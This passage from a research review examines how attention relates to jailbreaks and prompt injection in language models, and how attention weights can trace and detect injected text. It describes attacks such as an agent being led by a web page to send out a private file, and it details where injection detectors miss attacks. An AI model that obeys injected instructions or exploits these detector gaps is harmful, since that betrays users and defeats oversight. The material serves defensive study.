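| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

This experiment is much better evidence than the knockout, because it left 99% of the connections untouched and most of the attacks still failed, while the models' general knowledge hardly suffered. A small number of large weights seem to account for most of the attacks' effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues left other ways of choosing the connections to future work. Until someone compares them, we can't tell how much the effect depends on the size of the weights and how much on the content of the tokens behind them.

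### Successful attacks without large late weights

The relation between attention and success also depends on where the attack text is in the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared successful attacks on Llama-2-7B that put the attack text after the request with successful attacks that put it before. The study measured the attention from the target words of the answer to each part of the prompt.

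When the attack text came after the request, the later layers attended more to the attack text, as in earlier studies. When it came before, most layers still attended mainly to the request even though the attacks succeeded, and only some of the earlier layers attended more to the attack text. Eddoubi and colleagues saw the same trend in other models and concluded that attention alone is too narrow a measure of what matters in an attack.

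The causal mask offers a possible explanation. It lets the request's tokens attend to the attack text only if the attack text comes first. In that case, their hidden states may carry information from the attack text, and a late layer that attends to the request may be picking up that information, as in the two-layer relay. This would also fit the larger weights in the earlier layers. One could test the explanation by blocking the request's attention to the attack text and checking whether the attack still works.

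Another difference is that Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the words of the answer, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it from the fixed tokens before the answer. The attack text may have received large weights at the fixed tokens in both setups. Still, anyone who checked only late-layer weights from the answer would have missed these attacks.

Experiments on prompt injection point to a similar problem with looking at a single layer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a customer service agent and sent messages telling them to abandon it. When a model obeyed, they ran it again and replaced its hidden state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. They also tried replacing only the output of that layer's attention or feed-forward part. The table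 shows how often each replacement made Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, resist.

| Layer | Whole hidden state | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

By layer 24, the hidden state entering the layer already contains most of what determines whether the model obeys, and the attention in that layer adds little. This is consistent with the patching results for suffixes, where the researchers copied attention outputs in all layers at once, because attention in earlier layers must have helped build that state. But an attention heat map of the layer where an intervention works best could easily show nothing unusual.

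On two public collections with more varied wording, the replacement reversed only about 12% of cases, although it still worked best in the late layers. Changing a single token's state also had less effect in reasoning models and agents, where the decision may be spread over many generated tokens.

### Drowning out and pushing back

If attack text works mainly by drawing attention away from other text, restoring the lost attention should undo its effects. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) partly tested this while examining why an internal score that recognised harmful requests well ranked successful jailbreaks in the wrong order. Wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak text lowered the total attention to a 13-token system region of the prompt from 0.383 to 0.225, but correcting the score for this loss left the order reversed. The lost attention therefore didn't explain the reversed ranking.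 It may still contribute to the attacks' success, which this test didn't measure.

Other researchers have measured what attack text adds, often using the refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that largely determines whether a model refuses. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes suppress this direction and redirect attention in heads that contribute to it. This result fits either explanation, because a head could lose its refusal signal by attending less to the request or by attending to something that counts against refusal.

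Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, separated the contributions of the request from those of the attack text. They calculated how much each head in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B added to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, added less during successful attacks than when the model refused the same requests. Another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers, added more.

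They then divided each head's contribution among the tokens, using harmless requests as the baseline. The attack text typically contributed about −1.5 standard deviations in the early heads and about +1.5 in the middle heads, while the words of the original request contributed close to zero in both groups. The attack text therefore did more than take up attention. It pushed against refusal in some heads, like the fourth token with the value (0, −1), and towards refusal in others, so a head that attends to the attacker's text doesn't necessarily help the attacker.

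To test whether the early heads matter, Yin and colleagues weakened the heads' refusal signal with no attack text in the prompt. Llama-3-8B then answered 99.5% of the requests it had refused before, compared with 4.0% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads. Weakening this signal is thus enough to prevent refusal, although real attacks may also work in other ways. Of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 had succeeded against a request that the model otherwise refused, so the attacks they could study were unusual. The contributions also combine attention weights and values, so they don't show how much weight the attack text received.

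### Who seems to be speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a rival account of prompt injection. Chat formats tag each part of a conversation with its role, such as the developer's system message, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool output, such as a web page, as data. The paper argues that a model's representation of who is speaking depends mainly on style and other cues that an attacker can imitate, and much less on the tags.

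To measure this, they wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in the tags for each of five roles. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the tags around a token from its hidden state. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the tags affect the hidden states.

In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct. The average was 83% when all the tags were removed and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The hidden states therefore reflected how the text sounded and hardly reflected its tags. In four models, user-written messages from real conversations still registered as user text with a probability of 76 to 88% when placed inside tool tags.

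Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) while it was summarising a web page. Each page contained the same command to send out a private file, with different wording around it. Before the agent wrote anything, they measured how strongly the command registered as user text, then grouped the attacks by this measure. The agent obeyed the command in 2% of attacks in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

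The perceived role may not explain the whole increase, because different wording can change other things too. For example, some wording might make a command both sound more like the user and seem more urgent. The measure still predicted success when Ye and colleagues took into account which role the surrounding words claimed. In another set of attacks, they rewrote the injected text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This is evidence that style affects whether attacks succeed. To test whether the perceived role itself matters, a researcher could change the hidden states along the probe's direction without changing the text.

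Position affects perceived role as well as attention. In the same study, the later text came in the prompt, the less it registered as a system message, and inserting system tags made no difference.

### Competing accounts or successive steps

Role confusion and attention capture could easily be two steps in the same process, with the confusion coming first. A token's key is computed from its hidden state. If that state wrongly marks the token as the user's, its key will match the queries of heads that attend to user instructions, and those heads will give it more weight. In the feature-by-feature breakdown of attention scores, a query feature such as "needs an instruction" paired with a key feature such as "comes from the user" would add to the score.

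Attention can also affect which role a model assigns to text, such as user or tool. *Heads of Security* describes a defence in which each head learns how much to scale its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and tags. A program outside the model labels the tokens, for instance by marking all tool output as untrusted. In gpt-oss-20b, the defence made tool output register more clearly as tool output, and injected commands register less as user text, on probes designed by Ye and colleagues.

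The researchers trained only the scaling factors, so this change must have come through attention. Perceived role probably affects attention in one layer, which then affects perceived role in the next.

The accounts also cover somewhat different attacks. An unreadable suffix doesn't resemble text from a user or a developer, and in a jailbreak the request usually does come from the user, so the model needn't be mistaken about its source. Attention capture seems more useful for explaining such attacks. It is less useful for explaining why an agent obeys a command in one web page but ignores the same command in another, unless we also know why the first drew more attention. Ye and colleagues leave open whether role confusion explains other families of attack.

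Explaining an attack's success by large attention weights and explaining it by a misjudged role lead to different predictions in at least one case. Suppose the model mistakes an injected command for the user's, but we fix the attention weights at their values from a run where it ignored the command. If large weights cause attacks to succeed, this one should fail. If the misjudged role also changes the value vectors of the command's tokens, the attack might still succeed, because the heads would pass on different content with the same weights.

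### Whether attention is the flaw to fix

*Heads of Security* shows that changing attention can be an effective defence. The researchers trained attacking models against several targets and reported the highest success rate any attacker reached on each target. The defence lowered this rate from 97% to 10% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 99% to 1% for Llama-3.3-70B. It added only 46,080 scaling factors to Llama's 70 billion parameters.

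Llama's results on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the share of tasks it completed on AgentDyn, one of the agent benchmarks, fell from 34% to 18%. Attackers with full access to the defended gpt-oss-20b could still succeed, but they needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

This doesn't establish that attention was the original flaw. The defence adds a term for who wrote each token to the attention formula, and all information passing between positions has to go through attention. But someone has to supply the authorship labels, and the labels can't help when the attacker is the user. They are also awkward when a user wants the model to follow instructions from a document, such as a software installation guide. The method doesn't work directly in linear-attention layers, which make up most of Kimi K3.

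Research on image models gives mixed evidence on whether attacks succeed through attention. *PatchGuard* (2025) divided brain scans into five groups by how widely the last layer of an image transformer spread its attention. In groups with more widely spread attention, an attack did less damage to the model's ability to locate abnormalities. The scans may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. By contrast, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the feed-forward blocks seemed most susceptible to disturbances. Both could be right if attention spreads a disturbance across positions and the feed-forward blocks amplify it.

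Even where changing attention works as a defense, it can involve attending more to the attacker's text as well as less. In *Heads of Security*, most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. The researchers tested the two groups of heads separately on emails containing injected instructions, counting how often gpt-oss-20b obeyed by sending an email and how often it warned the user about the injection.

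| Scaling factors switched on | Obeyed the injection | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Only in heads that attend less to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Only in heads that attend more to untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

Increasing attention to untrusted text in some heads reduced how often the model followed injected instructions about as much as decreasing it in the others. The model rarely followed them in any condition, so these differences may come from only a few cases. But the difference in how often it warned about injections is large. With all the scaling factors on, it flagged only 3.1% of them, probably because attention to the text containing them was now low in most heads.

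## Tracing and detecting influence with attention weights

To find the passage behind an answer, or to detect an attack, we only need a measurement that reliably correlates with what we are looking for. Attention weights are a convenient candidate because the model already computes them. Removing passages measures influence more directly, but each removal requires another run of the model, so one answer about a long document can require hundreds of runs. If the weights from a single run could predict the results of those removals, they would be useful even if they did not explain the model's output.

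### One coefficient per head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a method called AT2, which builds on this idea. Earlier work averaged the weights over all heads, which predicted influence well in some models and badly in others.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a report on an American football game. They asked a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, for the shortest field goal by a kicker named Neil Rackers. It answered 21 yards, then added that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. For that second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 gave large weights to the three distances in the report, but head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 gave large weights to seemingly unrelated text. When they averaged the weights over all heads, an apparently arbitrary token scored highest.

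AT2 therefore learns how much to rely on each head:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record how much weight each head gives each source while the model writes its answer. A source is a piece of the prompt, such as a sentence or a token. AT2 adds up the weights on the source's tokens and averages them over the tokens of the answer.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, by masking attention to it in all heads and layers, and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times with different random choices.
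3. Do the same for 2,000 prompts, and find one coefficient per head so that the weighted sums predict these probabilities as well as possible.
4. For a new answer, multiply each head's weight on a source by that head's coefficient and add up the results.

If a_h(s) is the weight that head h gives source s, and θ_h is the head's coefficient, the score is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B a weight of 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads ranks B first, with 0.40 to A's 0.35. If the removals lead to coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the weighted sum is 1.21 for A and 0.27 for B.

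Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. The usual alternative fits a separate linear model to each answer, which takes at least 32 runs with parts of the input removed, so AT2 requires fewer runs overall after about 2,000 answers.

### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to test whether scores predict influence. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when we remove the k sources with the highest scores:

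top-k drop = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the top k sources)

If removing the top source lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its log-probability drops by log 4, or about 1.39. A larger drop is better, because a good method finds the sources whose removal lowers the answer's probability the most.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well the scores of all sources predict the effect of removing some of them. We remove random sets of sources, predict each result by adding up the remaining sources' scores, and compute the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. For example, if three sources have scores of 3, 1 and 0.5, the prediction after removing the first is 1.5.

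| Sources kept | Predicted total | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The predictions put the four cases in the right order except for the middle two, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

AT2 trains on the same kind of random removal that the LDS uses. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that the scores are faithful for random removal, but weaker evidence that they are faithful for other interventions, such as rewriting a sentence. As with other masking, some of the measured effects may also reflect how the model handles gaps in the text.

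### How well AT2 predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini as the models summarised news articles and answered questions about documents. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by tracing its final answers back to parts of that reasoning.

On both measures, AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each answer using 32 or more removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. AT2 took less than half as long as one run of the model. The gradient method needs a backward pass, which took more than eight times as long as AT2.

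On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages out of several, the model gave better answers when it answered again using only the passages with the highest AT2 scores. The improvement was larger than with passages chosen by averaging attention weights or by 32 removals.

These results answer part of the 2019 objection. Attention weights can predict influence in a transformer, but only after someone has measured influence thousands of times to find out which heads to use.

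### What a weighted sum misses

AT2 assumes that the effects of removing sources add up. Suppose an answer needs two facts from two different sentences. Removing either sentence destroys the answer, so removing both does no further damage, but AT2 predicts twice the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights don't capture such interactions between tokens.

Duplicates cause less trouble when we remove sources at random than when we remove them one at a time. If two sentences each give the date of a meeting, a random removal that drops one also drops the other half the time. The model then no longer has the date, so both sentences show some influence.

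Attention weights also can't separate the evidence for the chosen word from the evidence for its alternatives. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both. The program picks a word only after the model has computed the weights, so the weights behind that choice are the same whichever word it picks.

### Images in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same approach to models that reason about pictures. They divided each picture into regions, such as objects or blocks of text, and learned one coefficient per head from 32 random maskings of each training picture. Their method, VSTREAM, scores the regions while the model is still writing, so a user can see which parts of a diagram each step of the reasoning depends on. These are its average results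 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM, based on internal activations | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31 even though they contain no information about the picture, probably because they are all positive. With positive scores, keeping more regions always raises the predicted total, and it usually raises the probability of the original output too. If this explanation is right, plain averaging, at 0.40, is only slightly better than counting the regions that remain.

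VSTREAM performs only very slightly better than AttnLRP and TAM, but it is about 80 to 110 times as fast. However, Kang and colleagues trained it on cases where the model's final answer was correct, and a developer would most want to check cases where the answer was wrong.

### Learning from human highlights

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label. For each word, the network receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between the word and the token BERT uses for classification, for each of 12 heads. Mihaila trained the network on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human highlights.

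| Test task | Mihaila's network | Best of 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Grammar | 0.468 | 0.356 |

The network's advantage, which is in plausibility rather than faithfulness, carries over to tasks it wasn't trained on. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the more principled test in high-stakes uses, partly because removing words produces unnatural text. That criticism of removal is fair, but someone checking whether a medical model relied on the wrong evidence needs to know what the model used.

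### Tracing a bad answer to planted text

After a model gives an answer that an attacker wanted, the operator may want to find the text that caused it. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested methods for doing this on Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of tests, they inserted an instruction five times into documents of more than 10,000 words. In another, they used sets of 50 retrieved texts that included up to five false ones written to produce a particular wrong answer. Each method had to pick five passages. The table shows what share of the picked passages were planted, for one data set of each kind.

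| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Planted falsehoods (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 6% | 8.8 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 192.1 | 27% | 27.1 |
| ContextCite, random removals | 72% | 410.7 | 74% | 170.2 |
| Average attention | 77% | 2.1 | 75% | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 87% | 2.6 | 66% | 1.5 |
| Show the model one passage at a time | 94% | 4.2 | 77% | 2.1 |
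| AttnTrace | 99% | 21.7 | 95% | 8.1 |

AttnTrace changes plain averaging in two ways. Within a passage, it averages only the five largest token weights, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, each containing 40% of them. This helps because planted texts with the same message split the attention, so each one stands out more when a selection contains fewer of them. If m tokens have identical keys, for example, none can have more than 1/m of a head's weight.

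Removing one passage at a time did badly on this test because the model still produced the answer from the remaining copies. The method correctly measured the removed passage's influence as small, so the test doesn't rank methods by faithfulness.

AT2's results are more surprising, because it beat plain averaging on all three data sets with planted instructions but did worse on all three with planted falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suspect that attention spreads over the copies and that the useful heads differ between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2's coefficients transferred well, but they tested ordinary documents, which probably contain fewer competing copies.

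Wang and colleagues also checked whether the passages AttnTrace found mattered. With three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. After they removed the five passages AttnTrace picked, it succeeded 1% of the time.

### Attention Tracker

Traceback starts from a known bad answer, while a detector has to flag a problem before anyone has noticed it. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using attention for detection. It reported that in several models, some heads attended less to the original instruction when the data contained an injected one, which it called the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

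To find the heads that show this effect, the researchers used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected instruction. For each head, they measured the total weight that the last token of the prompt gave the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average for clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was above its average for attacks plus four standard deviations. In Llama-3-8B, this left 0.3% of the heads, or about three. The detector averages the weight on the instruction over these heads and flags a prompt when the average is low.

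Hung and colleagues reported AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across five models, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one collection of attacks and 0.97 to 0.99 on another called deepset. The choice of heads mattered here too, since using every head in Llama-3-8B lowered the deepset score from 0.99 to 0.82.

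### Misses and false alarms

AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses in use, because that depends on the threshold its operator sets. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured misses and false alarms for several detectors on Qwen3-8B. The data covered eight areas, such as coding and shopping, and included direct attacks, in which the user's message contradicted the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which a tool's output contained the injected instruction.

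| Detector | Direct: missed | Direct: false alarms | Indirect: missed | Indirect: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 49–95% | 0–2% | 1–49% | 1–15% |
| AlignSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

False alarms matter because most text is harmless. In the coding area, Attention Tracker missed 11% of indirect attacks and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless tool outputs. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 outputs contained attacks, it would catch about nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

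Some harmless text is hard to classify because it contains instructions that the model should follow. For example, a grammar checker's output might include an instruction for a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. AlignSentinel therefore sorts text into three groups: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. A small network classifies the text using the attention weights that every head gives the higher-priority instruction.

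AlignSentinel's training and test attacks came from the same benchmark, although the test used different assistants. On another benchmark, IHEval, its better version missed 4 to 10% of direct attacks, depending on the model, and almost no indirect ones.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that marks individual injected tokens. The detector learns how much to rely on each attention head and on each of the first few tokens of the model's response, so it can work only after the model begins responding.

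### When the useful heads change

Hung and colleagues argued that the important heads stay the same across data sets and attacks. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this claim on agents, which read long and structured tool outputs. They also built AttnDA, a detector that uses all heads but gives more weight to those whose attention differs strongly and consistently between attacks and harmless inputs, in either direction. The table shows the average AUROC over five models.

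| Test data | Attention Tracker, fitted to simple sentences | Attention Tracker, fitted to similar data | AttnDA, fitted to simple sentences | AttnDA, fitted to similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, short prompts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent, tool outputs | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo, agent tasks | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

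On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance, even when its heads were chosen using AgentDojo data. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during these attacks. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it uses only those whose attention to the instruction falls. AttnDA can use them, but its coefficients for AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those for the other data sets.

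The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, and InjecAgent had only 16 harmless samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Wang and colleagues found independent evidence that long inputs cause problems, although Hung and colleagues had reported that length made little difference. On documents of about 11,000 words, Attention Tracker missed 64% of attacks of one simple type and raised false alarms on 13% of clean documents. When AttnTrace first narrowed each document to three passages, these rates fell to 21% and 6%.

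A detector can also fit its training attacks too closely. Kawasaki and Lee tried a version of AttnDA that accounted for how heads vary together. When they trained it on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B, it scored 0.92 on AgentDojo but 0.41 on InjecAgent, where it usually rated harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks. The simpler version scored 0.88 on AgentDojo and 0.84 on InjecAgent. The more complicated version had probably learned patterns specific to AgentDojo's prompts.

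A classifier that used hidden states instead of attention weights had the same problem. It averaged 0.58 on data sets it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. Attention weights may transfer better because they contain less information about particular words.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A prompt can contain an injection that the model ignores. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated successful attacks from failed ones on two recent models. They compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts and report these AUROC values:

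| Method | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a classifier that detects injections from the hidden state of the last token. It detected failed attacks better than successful ones, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy for both the classifier and the model to recognise. The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system message in the model's hidden states. Like Attention Tracker, it was better at detecting successful attacks.

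Attention Tracker therefore seems to measure something closer to influence than to the presence of an injection. Gupta and Tembey warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack might explain the pattern instead. They had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded. These versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about the same for both models, so the strengthened wording is probably not the main reason for it.

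*BASIS* (2026) trains one classifier on attention weights to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will follow it. Gupta and Tembey report that the first detected injections perfectly in six models but scored only 0.707 at telling successful attacks from failed ones, while the second scored 0.953. Attention weights can evidently support both predictions, but a classifier that does well at one may do badly at the other.

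### Who can read the weights

All these methods need the model's attention weights, which users of closed models usually can't see. Hung and colleagues note that only a closed model's developers could run such a detector on it, unless they published a summary of the weights, such as the average weight on the instruction.

Even people who run an open model may not have its attention weights, because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention compute them in small pieces and never store the full table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed the weights they needed from saved hidden states, and AT2 still took less than half as long as one run of the model. In Kawasaki and Lee's test, storing all the weights raised peak memory for a prompt of 2,048 tokens from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Their detectors use only the weights of the last token, so a better program could avoid most of that increase.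 In hybrid models such as Kimi K3, most layers have no softmax weights to recompute.

Wang and colleagues partly worked around the lack of access to closed models' attention weights with a method called AttnTrace. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt and the closed model's answer, then used Llama's attention weights to look for planted text. For GPT-5, this found 92% of the passages with planted instructions. Removing the passages that AttnTrace picked lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Using Llama's attention weights, AttnTrace found the passage with that instruction in 36 seconds.

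### A useful signal need not be the cause

Llama's attention weights located the text that had changed GPT-5's answers, even though the weights had no part in producing those answers. This worked because Llama attends to text relevant to the answer, and GPT-5 had used the same text. The method could miss a passage that GPT-5 relied on in a way that Llama doesn't.

Within a single model, a head's attention weights can also predict an effect that the head barely contributes to. Suppose one head copies a date from a passage into the answer, while another attends to the same passage but adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Both heads' weights predict the effect of removing the passage equally well, so AT2 could give the second head a large coefficient.

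Attention Tracker's signal is ambiguous in a similar way. If role confusion comes first, the fall in attention to the user's instruction may be a symptom of a successful attack, not its cause. A new attack could then cause the same confusion without changing the monitored heads' attention, and the detector would miss it. A good detection rate on known attacks can't rule this out, and Gupta and Tembey call for experiments that intervene on the model.
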